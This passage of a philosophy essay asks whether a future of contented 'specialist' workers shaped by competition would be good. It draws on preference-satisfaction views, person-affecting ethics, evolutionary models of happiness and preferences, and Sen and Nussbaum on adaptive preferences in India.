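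Peter Singer has defended a similar idea, the debit view of preferences, in arguing that killing one person and creating another does not leave things as they were. On this view, creating an unmet preference opens a debit, and satisfying the preference only cancels it. McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that the view is untenable. Singer does not seem to hold it in its strictest form. In a discussion on the National Humanities Center website (2011), he agreed that credits can outweigh debits, and said his point was only that creating someone new does not make up for thwarting the plans of a person one kills.

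If credits count for something, the ranking depends on how much they count. Suppose all the desires are equally strong, each unmet desire counts −1, and each fulfilled desire counts w. Then A is worth 1,000 × (6w − 4), B is worth 1,000 × w, and C is worth 0. If w is 0, we have antifrustrationism. If w is above 0 but below two thirds, B is best and A is worse than nothing. Between two thirds and 0.8, A is better than the empty world but worse than B. Above 0.8, A is the best of the three. So two people who both judge futures entirely by preferences can disagree about whether the generalists' world is the best or the worst because they disagree about how bad frustration is compared with how good satisfaction is, and the inhabitants' preferences can't settle that disagreement.

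### Worse for whom?

Many people doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for nobody. The resulting view about outcomes, which Parfit calls the Narrow Telic Principle, is that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one.

B is not worse than A for the specialists, since they would not exist in A, and never existing would not be better for them. It is not worse for the generalists either, because they would not exist in B. So B is not worse than A, and a critic cannot object to B on anyone's behalf.

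The narrow principle also implies that A is not worse than B, since B is not better for anyone, and that C is not worse than either, since nobody exists in C to be badly off. Parfit imagines everyone choosing to live for a thousand years by a method that makes them unable to have children. Human history would end when they died, and the narrow principle implies that this would be no worse than a long and splendid future. Anyone who uses the principle to answer critics of B must therefore also give up the claim that B is good to the extent that its inhabitants' lives go well.

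A few philosophers accept these results. David Boonin thinks an act is not wrong if it is worse for no one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suspects that we resist this because a low quality of life is usually a sign that someone has been made worse off, and we forget that it isn't in non-identity cases. The encyclopedia replies that people who know Parfit's cases keep this difference in mind and still object. Boonin's diagnosis may explain our reaction to the specialists better than our reaction to Clare. We can easily pity the specialists by imagining a music lover chained to a desk, but no such person exists in B.

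Matters get worse for the narrow approach when some people exist in more than one outcome. Parfit compares three cases:

- Mary lives to seventy and Kate to fifty.
- Kate lives to sixty and Ruth to twenty-five.
- Ruth lives to thirty and Jill to ten.

If we consider only people who exist in both cases being compared, the second case is better than the first, because Kate gains ten years, and the third is better than the second, because Ruth gains five. Yet the total falls from 120 years of life to 85 and then to 40. Gradually replacing one kind of descendant with another could follow this pattern. At each stage, the people who live through the change do slightly better, the newcomers' lives are worse than the lives they displace, and a judge who considers only the survivors approves every step.

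### The procreation asymmetry

A more moderate version of the person-affecting idea starts from the common view that couples have no duty to have children merely because the children would be happy. Narveson (1967) argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* that even utilitarians can agree. Their principle that everyone should be as happy as possible applies to whoever exists, and it does not imply that there should be more people. But if a child would be miserable, that is a reason not to have it. Philosophers call this pair of views the procreation asymmetry. Narveson later summarized the first half in the slogan that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people.

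*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* calls the version of this view that applies to preferences "preference-affecting". It favours satisfying preferences, but is neutral about creating new preferences that will be satisfied. It therefore gives us no reason to bring about B for the specialists' sake. It would give us a reason against B if they were miserable, but they are not.

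*Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) and *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* both defend the asymmetry at length. Defenders of the asymmetry can still care whether the world ends up empty. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer rejects any view that requires us to create people just because they would be happy, but he does not deny that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction. He can say that B is better than C without saying that anyone must create the specialists because they would be satisfied.

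Parfit's main argument against the asymmetry concerns someone called Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Clearly it would be worse if Sam existed. But this can't be because he would otherwise have been better off, since he would not have existed. His suffering must be bad for him in itself, without being worse than some alternative. If a life can be bad for someone in this way, Parfit saw no reason why it could not also be good for them in this way. He allowed that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but thought the difference could only be one of degree. *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* also concludes that it is good to make happy people.

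I find Parfit's argument hard to answer as a point about outcomes, but it is less damaging to a defender who is talking about duties. A miserable specialist would have a grievance against us for creating them, whereas we fail nobody if we don't create a happy one. Parfit granted that this has moral force, but pointed out that people with good lives would also have reason to be grateful.

### Benefits to people who would not otherwise exist

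Parfit's own solution is to keep the idea that morality is about what is good for people, but drop the requirement that someone must be better or worse off than she would have been. He says that we give a person an existential benefit if we cause her to exist and her life is worth living. His Wide Principle holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have, even if the people are different. On this principle, Clare should wait because she could give much more to a later child than to an earlier one.

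This principle implies that B is better than A, as long as the satisfaction score measures how much a life benefits the person who has it. The argument from satisfaction now has the support it was missing, based on what is good for people, and it doesn't have to claim that those who were never born have a complaint.

Parfit added a safeguard against favoring huge populations with poor lives. He counted both how much an outcome benefits people in total and how much it benefits each person. Suppose one future contains a million people at level 1,000 and another contains a hundred billion people at level 1. The second provides a hundred times more benefit in total, but each person gets a thousandth as much. Parfit thought the loss to each person mattered more, so he judged the first future better.

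The safeguard does not protect against specialists. Replacing the ninety generalists with 10,240 specialists raises the total benefit from 54 to 10,240 and the benefit to each person from 0.6 to 1.0. Setting a critical level or taking averages does not help either. All these devices protect against crowds of people who get little of what they want, but the specialists get everything they want. A critic who still thinks a specialist's life is thin has to challenge the measure. If the measure gave the generalist's life a higher value than the specialist's, the Wide Principle would support A as firmly as it now supports B.

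### Being glad to exist

Everyone in B is glad to be alive. A specialist has to exist to keep her ledgers, so she has no reason to wish she had never been created. Perhaps her gladness justifies creating her after the fact.

The best defence of this idea that I know, Pallies's *Pessimism and Procreation*, argues only that even if life turned out to be bad for us on balance, it would often be permissible to create people who would approve of having been created. Pallies describes someone who wants to wake his sick father to watch a meteor shower. The father will feel worse for it and will sleep through an equally beautiful sunrise, but his son knows him well enough to be sure that he will be glad to have been woken. Pallies argues that the father's later approval weakens the reason against waking him, so waking him can be permissible even though it leaves him worse off, and that the same holds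 for having children.

On this account, gladness can make an act permissible without making the result good. Pallies even denies that widespread gladness is strong evidence that life is good for people. He expects most of us to approve of having come into existence even if life is a mixture of pleasure and pain, success and failure, because our approval does not depend only on our own well-being.

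The father also existed before anyone woke him, and his child was relying on what he already cared about. A specialist has no earlier values for her creators to consult, and they can make her approval certain by choosing what she will want. Elster's complaint about the fox applies here with a small change, since it would be odd to justify creating someone by an opinion that her creation produced. Gregory Kavka's slave child case raises the same worry. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a couple agrees, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living, and would not have existed without the contract. Even if the child grew up glad to be alive, few people would think any better of the couple.

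People's later gladness that they exist can't help us compare A with B, because the generalists in A would be glad to exist too. Likewise, both the child Clare has now and the child she could have had by waiting would be glad to exist. Parfit compares Clare with Sarah, who could only have children who would die at forty. Sarah does nothing wrong by having a child. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers and can expect the same gratitude, but she could easily have had a child who would live twice as long. To see what is wrong with her choice, we have to consider that other child, who will never exist and so can never be glad or sorry.

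### What people alive now want for their descendants

Many people alive today want there to be people in the remote future, and want them to love music and have friends. If B comes about, they won't get what they wanted. The preference standard leaves out these wishes, even though a wish about the year 3000 can be fulfilled or unfulfilled, just as a wish about tomorrow can. A defender of the standard therefore has to count these wishes or explain why they don't matter.

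One explanation is that these wishes are not about the wisher's own life. Parfit set aside his wish about the stranger for this reason, and Greaves and Lederman mention the same worry about the preferences that lead people to give to charity. But the explanation does not cover people who, like Parfit's exile, have made their descendants' lives part of their own. SJ Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek go further, arguing in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (edited by Campbell and Torpman, 2023) that we wrong people in the past if we squander the sacrifices they made for their successors.

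The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a different reason for leaving some preferences out. He distinguished personal preferences, about what I get, from external preferences, about what other people get. If non-swimmers who admire athletes vote for a swimming pool, the swimmers' wishes count twice, and if many people despise a group, its members' wishes count for less than they should. Dworkin thought a government that counted external preferences would fail to treat its citizens as equals. A music lover today who wants there to be no specialists has an external preference. Counting it would mean rating the specialists' future lower because outsiders dislike their way of life, which is close to what Hanson fears.

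But Dworkin was writing about citizens who exist whatever the government decides. If A comes about, no specialist receives less than an equal share, because there are no specialists. His argument would need a further premise to protect people who are merely possible. It would also have to apply to everyone, including specialists. A specialist who wanted ledgers everywhere to be accurate, whoever kept them, would have an external preference too, and she could lose her entire perfect score if it were left out.

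People today also want different things for the future. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some people care about having descendants who resemble us, while others care about the quality of the values that govern the future and would accept very alien descendants as long as they became alien for the right reasons. Someone in the second group might be content with specialists whose ancestors had chosen that life after long reflection, but appalled by identical specialists produced by competition. Some writers would even welcome a successor species. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, quotes Julian Savulescu's suggestion that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line", though Rueda argues against pursuing such a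 programme.

If present wishes do count, their effect depends on the view we started with. Suppose that 1,000 people are alive now, and that all of them prefer A to B. For someone who adds up scores, B leads by 400, so A wins only if the average person alive now loses more than 0.4 of her score when B comes about, which is a lot for one wish about distant strangers. With n people in each future instead of 1,000, B's lead is 0.4 × n. Nobody's score can fall by more than 1, so once n passes 2,500, B wins however much the people alive now prefer A. A future that lasts for many generations, or in which people can copy themselves, would easily exceed that number.

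For an antifrustrationist, counting present people's wishes makes B better than C, the empty world. Suppose each of the 1,000 present people wishes for there to be descendants and also for there to be descendants who love music. A fulfils both wishes, B fulfils only the first, and C fulfils neither. This adds 1,000 unmet desires to B and 2,000 to C. A is still the worst of the three, with 4,000 unmet desires.

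On a narrow person-affecting view, the same wishes determine the ranking. People alive now exist whichever future follows, so one of these futures can be worse than another only for them. If the fulfilment of such wishes is part of their well-being, A is better than B and B is better than C, however many specialists there would be and however satisfied they were. A defender of the specialists who relied on non-identity to answer critics would therefore leave only the critics' preferences to count.

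Parfit did not think that present people determine which outcome is better, but he found it fairly plausible that we ought sometimes to give smaller benefits to people who already exist instead of larger benefits to future people, much as parents ought to save their own children before a larger number of strangers. By that reasoning, people today might be entitled to steer towards A even if B were the better future. But he warned that if every generation puts its own members first, each may leave the next a little worse off, until together they have wrecked the Earth.

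## How selection changes what agents want, and whether they get it

The specialists' perfect score is an assumption of the example. The argument from satisfaction requires more than an example, because its first premise is that workers shaped by competition have what they want. That premise is partly a claim about evolution, so we begin with how selection changes an average.

### The Price equation

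In 1970 George Price, an American working on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Each agent has two numbers. The first, w, is how many successors she leaves. The second, z, can be any trait that comes in degrees, and here it is her satisfaction score. Δz is the gap between her successors' average score and her own. From one generation to the next,

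change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w·Δz) / mean w

E is the average over the first generation. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with higher scores tend to leave more successors.

An agent with w successors adds w people to the next generation, whose average score is z + Δz, so the new mean is E(w(z + Δz)) / mean w. This is the sum of E(wz) / mean w and E(w·Δz) / mean w. By the definition of covariance, E(wz) equals Cov(w, z) plus mean w times mean z. Subtracting the old mean, mean z, therefore leaves the two terms of the equation, Cov(w, z) / mean w and E(w·Δz) / mean w.

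The first term measures selection, and it is zero if everyone leaves the same number of successors. The second measures change along each line of descent, and it is zero if successors have the same scores as the agents they come from. If we treat a person next year as the "successor" of the same person this year, the second term measures individual adaptation, such as the fox's.

Suppose that specialists make up 1 percent of a population and leave 1.02 successors each, while generalists leave one. Successors are exact copies, so the second term is zero. Mean satisfaction starts at 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.604. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.4, or about 0.00008. Dividing by the mean of w hardly changes this, so mean satisfaction rises by about 0.00008 in one generation, too little to notice. When the two kinds are equally common, it rises by about 0.002 in one generation, roughly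 twenty-five times as much.

The ratio of specialists to generalists starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 2 percent per generation. Specialists make up half the population after about 232 generations, when 1.02ᵗ = 99, and 99 percent after about 464, when 1.02ᵗ = 99². Mean satisfaction is then 0.996, though no individual became more satisfied.

The second term alone could produce the same rise. If everyone left one successor, and each successor scored about 0.0008 higher than her parent, the average would also rise from 0.604 to 0.996 in 464 generations.

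At 25 years per generation, specialists would need about 5,800 years to reach half the population, while uploads that copied themselves every week would need about four and a half years. The advantage would also have to last that long. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that technology has recently changed too fast for the best-adapted institutions and practices to spread before something else becomes advantageous. If technological change eventually slows, advantages may last long enough for selection to spread them.

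### Success without satisfaction

In the example, the specialists' high score has nothing to do with why they multiply. They may leave more successors because they work every evening. The Price equation is an accounting identity that holds for any trait, whether or not the trait affects anyone's success, so the winners' satisfaction could just as easily be low.

A hypothetical third kind of agent, the striver, wants only to keep a longer ledger than anybody else. Strivers work as hard as specialists and also leave 2 percent more successors than generalists. But only one striver at a time can have the longest ledger, so nearly all score 0. The table shows how mean satisfaction changes if either specialists or strivers start at 1 percent of the population.

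| Generation | Share of newcomers | Mean if they are specialists | Mean if they are strivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.604 | 0.594 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.627 | 0.559 |
| 232 | 50% | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 350 | 91% | 0.965 | 0.053 |
| 464 | 99% | 0.996 | 0.006 |

A breeder who picked the hens that seemed most content in cages would be selecting for satisfaction itself. Employers who copied whoever produced the best ledgers would be selecting for good bookkeeping instead, even though competition is equally fierce in both cases.

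Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers around them. But farming got more food out of the same land, so it supported larger populations, and farmers tended to win territorial fights with foragers. Over thousands of years the foragers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. Probably few people would have chosen this. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" when competition pushes it in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, though he allows that such a future might still turn out well. Like Bostrom, he thinks competition might give digital workers either more joy in their work or more fear of underperforming. A fearful worker may want above all not to fall behind, and where employers rank workers against each other, some workers will always fall behind and so not get what they want.

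Gao and Edelman's *Between Pleasure and Contentment* (2016) uses a computer simulation to show how happiness can affect selection without being what selection favours. The simulation placed 400 foragers on a 200-by-200 grid. Each had a momentary happiness, which rose when it found food, and a longer-term happiness, which averaged momentary happiness over recent days and also responded to its ups and downs. A weighted mix of the two set the forager's motivation. If motivation exceeded a threshold based on its past levels, the forager searched farther afield; otherwise it stayed closer. At the end of each generation, the half that had gathered the most food, minus energy spent, left offspring with the same traits, so happiness affected reproduction only by influencing where the forager searched.

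The traits that spread depended on the food supply. Where food was scarce, foragers that relied mostly on longer-term happiness took over, and a longer memory for past happiness also helped. Where food was abundant, foragers that relied on momentary happiness did better. Foragers with a positive outlook, whose longer-term happiness responded more to good events than to bad ones, won in all four environments that Gao and Edelman first tried. But foragers with a negative outlook won when 70 percent of the items on the map were made poisonous.

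They also let part of a forager's happiness depend on how it was doing compared with eight others chosen at random. Foragers that gave this comparison 80 percent of the weight dominated when food was scarce, and those that gave it 20 or 40 percent dominated when food was plentiful. (The paper's abstract describes comparison as more harmful under scarcity, which contradicts these results.) Comparisons roughly cancel out across a population, because some foragers can be ahead of the average only if others are behind it. So the more weight comparison gets, the less a good harvest for everyone raises average happiness. The experiments recorded which traits spread, not how happy the survivors were, so they give no direct evidence on whether selection produces satisfied or dissatisfied agents.

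### A benchmark that keeps moving

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, offer a reason why evolution might make contentment temporary. They treat happiness as a measuring tool that a person uses to rank her options. They argue that the most useful tool has a moving reference point, so happiness keeps returning to its long-term mean.

In a 2005 draft, Rayo and Becker describe a forager who has to make a choice, such as which tree to climb. Her choice and some luck determine her harvest y, which gives her a level of happiness V(y). She picks the option with the highest expected happiness, but her happiness must stay between 0 and 1, and she cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by no more than a small amount ε. Rayo and Becker ask which function V would lead her to gather the most fruit. They describe evolution as an employer designing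 a bonus scheme, as a metaphor for where a long process of trial and error would end up.

The best V is a single step, equal to 0 for harvests below a benchmark and 1 for harvests at or above it. If V instead rose gently over every possible harvest, most of its limited range would go to harvests that are not at stake in the forager's choice, and two good trees would feel much the same to her. As ε shrinks towards zero, the benchmark approaches the harvest she can expect from her best option.

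This benchmark has to move when her opportunities do. Suppose that her harvest on day t is

yₜ = φₜ + θₜ, where θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + rₜ

Here φₜ is the quality of her choice, θₜ stands for circumstances that persist from one day to the next, and rₜ is the day's luck. If she chooses equally well every day, then yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + rₜ. Yesterday's harvest is the best prediction of today's, so it becomes the benchmark. If she gathers 10, 14 and 13 pieces of fruit on three consecutive days, she is happy on the second day and unhappy on the third, although 13 is more than she had on the first. If luck follows a bell curve, she will be happy about half the time, whether she usually brings home ten pieces or a thousand.

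When neighbours share the same weather, comparing a forager's harvest with theirs helps show whether she chose well or had good conditions. The benchmark then depends on their harvests as well as her own past ones. In the simplest version that combines the two, she is happy if her harvest has grown by at least as much as the average harvest around her. She would mind a neighbour who had just overtaken her more than one who had always been richer.

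On this account, a specialist who felt equally pleased with any ledger would be bad at distinguishing a good bookkeeping method from a slightly better one. The model therefore gives us reason to doubt that selection would produce lasting felt satisfaction. The doubt is weaker for agents very different from us, because the result depends on the two limits. If ε were exactly zero, any V that rose steadily with the harvest would rank the options correctly, and the benchmark would not need to move. Rayo and Becker had ancestral foragers in mind, but an engineer redesigning an upload's mind might be able to loosen either limit.

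The model does not determine whether the forager gets what she wants. Rayo and Becker distinguish the happiness she feels after the harvest from the ranking of options that guides her choice beforehand, but neither the happiness nor the ranking determines what her preferences are about. Suppose her usual harvest doubles. If she wants fruit, she gets more of what she wants. If she wants to beat yesterday's harvest, she still succeeds about half the time. If she wants to climb the best available tree, she was already succeeding. An observer who saw only which trees she climbed could not tell which of these desires she had, though they give her quite different satisfaction scores.

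### Preferring what one already has

Another economist, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, has argued that natural selection favours people who like what they have. His *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (2012) defines preferences as adaptive if people value their present situation more highly, relative to the alternatives, than they would if they were in a different one. This definition does not require that anyone's options were limited. One of his examples is a classroom experiment in which half the students receive a coffee mug. On average, the owners ask substantially more to sell their mugs than the other students are willing to pay for one.

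His argument for their survival value starts with someone who has the opposite habit of wanting things more once they are gone. She sells her piano for €500. She then values a piano at more than €700, so she buys a similar one for €700. She was glad to make each trade, but together they left her with much the same piano and €200 less. If many people were like this, others could make a living by exploiting them. Von Weizsäcker expects such preferences to disappear, partly because people learn from their losses and partly because, when life was harsher, those who kept losing would have left fewer surviving children.

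This counts against the opposite habit but does not favour adaptive preferences over fixed ones, because someone who values a piano at €500 whether or not she owns one cannot lose money in this way either. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, treats fixed preferences as the borderline case. He represents the degree of adaptiveness by a number γ, which is positive for adaptive preferences, zero for fixed ones and negative for the opposite habit. He then lets γ drift at random over time and assumes, without deriving it, that survival is best over a range of positive values and worse both below and far above that range. Under these assumptions, most people end up with a positive γ.

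He has a better argument for positive values, based on learning. Human beings survive by acquired skills, and parents who make a child practise the piano are counting on her coming to like it. If practice made children dislike playing, the only adults who wanted to play would be those who had never learned. A species that learned this way could hardly have survived by its skills.

Even if he is right, people can prefer what they have without being satisfied with it. Von Weizsäcker himself observes that people in Britain, Germany and Switzerland have plenty of complaints about their health systems, but that large majorities in each country would vote against switching to either of the others. If we compare only those three systems, a British voter who ranks her own first has a score of 1. If we add a British system with shorter waiting lists, her score falls, and she may have that comparison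 in mind when she complains.

This also helps to reconcile von Weizsäcker with Rayo and Becker, whose predictions seem opposed. A woman can stop noticing how pleasant her house is and still refuse to sell it for twice what she paid. Her feelings have returned to their usual level, but her preference for keeping the house has grown stronger.

Von Weizsäcker thinks we can say when people are better off even though their preferences keep changing. A person who has A may prefer it to B, but come to prefer B once she has that instead. There may be a path of small steps from A to B in which she prefers each step to what she has at the time, and no such path back. He would then count B as better. He proves that, under certain assumptions, such paths never lead back to where they started if preferences are adaptive. His book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024) defends a form of welfare economics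 that doesn't rely on fixed preferences.

His ranking may reassure an economist comparing baskets of groceries, but it is less reassuring about the generalists. Suppose a generalist gives up a friend for slightly better ledgers, gets used to the change, and then gives up another, until she has no friends left. If she welcomed each trade and would not welcome the reverse, her life with nothing but ledgers would count as an improvement.

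### Fitness and utility

In *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (2014), the philosopher Armin Schulz gives several reasons not to equate what selection favours with what agents want. He accepts that the two will often go together. An animal that prefers what is good for it biologically is more likely to do what helps it reproduce, and if such preferences are heritable, they can spread. But he notes that the match is looser in a species with culture, because people also pick up tastes for things that are merely popular or entertaining.

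The deeper difference appears when the standard for judging success changes. Prairie dogs that face extreme swings in temperature could evolve to tolerate them, or they could dig tunnels where the temperature is steady. Biologists call the second solution niche construction, and they can easily compare it with the first because expected offspring measures success in both cases. A driver who wants a new car could buy one or teach herself to prefer her old car. Her options have no common measure, because her utilities before and after her preferences change represent different rankings, and an economist may rescale either set of utilities without changing the other.

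Schulz concludes that selection and utility-maximising choice lead to the same result only under three conditions:

- Fitness and utility must rank the options in the same order.
- Utilities must be comparable across different sets of preferences, unless the case involves only one set.
- The best option nearby must also be the best option overall, because selection proceeds by small improvements and can get stuck, while an ideal chooser considers everything available.

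The second condition matters for the example of the 464 generations. We can compare the number of successors between generalists and specialists directly, but their satisfaction scores are comparable only because we set everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1. Schulz finds that rule plausible in some cases but not others. If we count fulfilled desires instead, the covariance between successors and satisfaction is negative, though every agent leaves as many successors as before.

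Schulz also points out that acting as if one had a preference can be enough for reproductive success. He supposes that people have the most children if they commit to their current partner, say by marrying, and stop looking for a better one. That would not mean they prefer the partner they have. Similarly, an employer who copies the most accurate bookkeepers may get some who love accuracy and some who long for music but have excellent self-control. If both groups keep equally good books, selecting for accuracy will not favor either, even though only the first group has what it wants.

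### Wanting descendants

Economists have also tried to work out which preferences selection would favour. Hanson's *Evolved Preferences* (1997) summarises two such attempts. According to Hanson, Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990) examines how heavily people in our tribal past would have discounted the future (valued benefits less for coming later) once selection had reached equilibrium. He reports that sexual reproduction in a stable population should favour discounting by an average factor of two per generation. He adds that the rate varied with age and sex, and that young men discounted the future much more heavily than children or men over 35.

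The other paper, by Lawrence Blume and David Easley (1992), concerns investors who reproduce asexually, among whom selection favours those who are as patient as possible, somewhat averse to risk, and accurate in their beliefs. Hanson thought that this kind of selection would matter more as people found ways other than sex to pass on information, and he predicted a future of very patient and cautious agents. Patience and caution affect how agents pursue a goal, but we can't infer from them what the goal is, such as music or ledgers, or whether the agents will achieve it.

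In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson later argued that our descendants will probably come to value having descendants, directly and knowingly. People today instead have a mix of habits and desires that used to result in children. Hanson expects agents who know they want more descendants to do better in a world of many changing environments, because they can work out how to get them in each new place. He applies this to biological and artificial descendants alike, and to almost any society that still allows selection. If a government controlled reproduction, for example, selection would favour agents who were good at winning its approval, but they would seek that approval as a way of having more descendants.

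If Hanson is right, we can largely work out from arithmetic whether these people will get what they want. In a population of constant size, agents average one surviving successor each, so agents who each want two cannot all succeed. They can all succeed while the population doubles every generation, but finite resources will eventually stop this growth. Agents who want their line to last forever are even less likely to succeed, because in a constant population that reproduces by copying, chance alone eventually ends almost every line.

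Their prospects are worse still if they want to do better than others, and Hanson describes the favoured values as producing many descendants "relative to rivals". Suppose each of n agents wants as large a share of the next generation as possible, and its score is the share it gets, from 0 to 1. The shares add up to 1, so the average score is 1/n, or 0.001 in a population of a thousand. Harder work can change who gets the larger shares but cannot raise the average. These agents would be much more like the strivers than like the specialists.

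Hanson allows that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also serve other things people value. But he doubts that anyone could keep the right conditions in place for very long. Schulz's point about behaviour suggests another gap in the prediction, because selection would favour agents who act as if they wanted descendants, and some of them might do so for the sake of something else.

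### Whether other wants can keep up

A common counterargument is that generalists can copy specialists. A music lover who thinks far enough ahead can see that evenings at the concert hall will reduce her influence later. So she can keep ledgers as diligently as the specialist, invest what she earns, and plan to spend it on music when the competition is over. If every generalist does this, generalists leave as many successors as specialists do. The covariance between what agents want and how many successors they leave falls to zero, and the population stays at 99 percent generalists. The selection for patience in Blume and Easley's result even helps generalists, since it favours agents who can wait, whatever they are waiting for.

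The strategy is harder to copy than it looks, because the music lover has to make sure that her successors still love music, or her saving will not get her what she wants. An agent who is content with any successors can skip this checking and experiment more freely with new kinds of mind. Even if that gave the music lover's rivals an advantage of only 0.1 percent per generation instead of 2 percent, they would still grow from 1 percent of the population to half, though in about 4,600 generations instead of 232. The music lover may also refuse to copy methods that involve deceit or cruelty.

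Agreements can solve some of these problems. Two rivals who both want something besides growth can agree to slow down, as two states can agree to stop building weapons, because each would rather use the resources for something else. A rival who wants growth for its own sake has no such reason to agree. She will also keep putting all her gains into further growth, while the music lover must eventually use some of hers to hear any music.

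Waiting also lowers satisfaction, which matters more here than the risk of losing. If copying the specialists leaves each generalist no time for any of the ten things she wants, mean satisfaction drops from 0.604 to 0.01 as soon as all the generalists start waiting, and it stays there until they stop. Some of them may mainly want their distant successors to have music, and they will get their wish if the plan works. The rest keep their desires but do not fulfill them.

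The plan therefore depends on the competition ending. Assadi discusses three ways people could escape competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or weapons and defences that make it easy to protect what one has. He adds that AI systems with unchanging goals might preserve a civilisation's values for a very long time. Hanson thinks the only way out is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He thinks this would need a strong government over the whole civilisation and might cause that civilisation to decay slowly, so he does not consider it worth doing. If the competition never ends, the patient generalists will keep doing other people's bookkeeping and never fulfil any of their ten desires.

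## The adaptive preference objection and the human cases behind it

If selection leaves people wanting things they rarely get, their future is already bad by the preference standard. A population that wants little and gets it is a harder case. Economists and philosophers who study poverty have argued for decades about people who seem to be in this position, and their best-known examples come from India.

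### Small mercies

The economist Amartya Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, objected to measuring how well off people are by their happiness or their fulfilled desires. Deprived people, he wrote, may be used to inequality, unaware that things could change, and resigned to their fate. For someone with these beliefs it makes good sense to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, because this saves her from disappointment. But Sen insisted that a person who is underfed or overworked is "deeply deprived no matter what the utility metrics say". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later pressed a similar objection, which runs roughly as follows:

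1. People who live for a long time with few options often come to want only what they can get.
2. Once they get it, they can be content, with their desires fulfilled, while they are still hungry, ill or overworked.
3. People who are hungry, ill or overworked are badly off, whatever they want or feel.
4. So their contentment is poor evidence of how well their lives are going.
5. So fulfilling their desires does not make their lives go well.

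Step 4 is a conclusion about what we can learn by asking people whether they are content. It would still follow if the third premise were replaced with a weaker one, that people give much the same answer in good circumstances and bad. A desire theorist can accept step 4, because a person may say she is content while many of her desires remain unfulfilled.

Step 5 is a constitutive conclusion, about what a good life consists in, and a desire theorist has to reject it. She will say that the third premise begs the question if it covers people who know all their options and would still rather stay as they are. Critics of the willing workers need Step 5, because the example stipulates that the workers really have what they want, so pointing out that workers' reports are unreliable does not help.

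Sen also thought that low expectations help cause deprivation. He described family members as bargainers who all gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. Other things being equal, a woman who values her own well-being less gets a worse deal. She may then get less education and less paid work, which weakens her position in later bargains. If Sen is right, a wife's lack of complaint may be a sign that she is doing badly.

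### Widows, widowers and the state of Kerala

Sen's most famous evidence is a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in Singur, near Calcutta. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) attributes the survey to B. D. Lal and S. C. Seal of the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health. According to the figures usually quoted, 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. Widows in rural Bengal had little reason to be healthier than widowers, and Sen took the gap as a sign that the women had learned to expect little.

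The widows were reporting on their own health, and a woman who overlooks her anaemia may still want very much to be well. So the survey supports the evidential conclusion but has little bearing on the constitutive one.

Sen later found a similar pattern across Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy and longest lives in the country, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with very poor schools and medical facilities, had the lowest rate. Reported rates of the same diseases were higher in the United States than in Kerala. Sen's explanation was that people with more education and better health care are better at noticing what is wrong with them.

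Individual-level data fit this explanation less well. Subramanian and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested it on large Indian surveys from the 1990s and 2004. If disadvantaged people fail to perceive illness, those with less schooling should report less of it. But people with no formal education were about two and a half times as likely as people with post-secondary education to report having been sick in the previous fifteen days. Srinivasan and colleagues also found more reported illness among poorer people, in data from 2014. However, they cite Dilip (2002), who found that in Kerala, people in the highest spending group were 41 percent more likely to report an illness than people in the lowest.

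Sen could still be right that poor people under-report illness. Suppose that unschooled villagers have ten illnesses a year and mention six, while graduates have four and mention all of them. The villagers still report more illness than the graduates, so their answers correctly show that they are the sicker group. The later surveys are evidence against the stronger claim that deprivation makes people's answers useless.

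Reported illness also depends heavily on the question asked. India's National Sample Survey at first counted people as ill if they had spent at least 24 hours in bed or could not carry on their normal activities. From the early 1960s, it counted people as ill if they felt ill. Srinivasan and colleagues regret the change, because an interviewer could at least in principle have checked the earlier criteria.

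### The women Nussbaum met

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), Nussbaum describes women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln, where women were paid less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She didn't complain, and according to Nussbaum she wasted no mental energy getting upset about things that could not be changed. Nussbaum also visited severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme set out to raise their consciousness. Afterwards they were much more discontented and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

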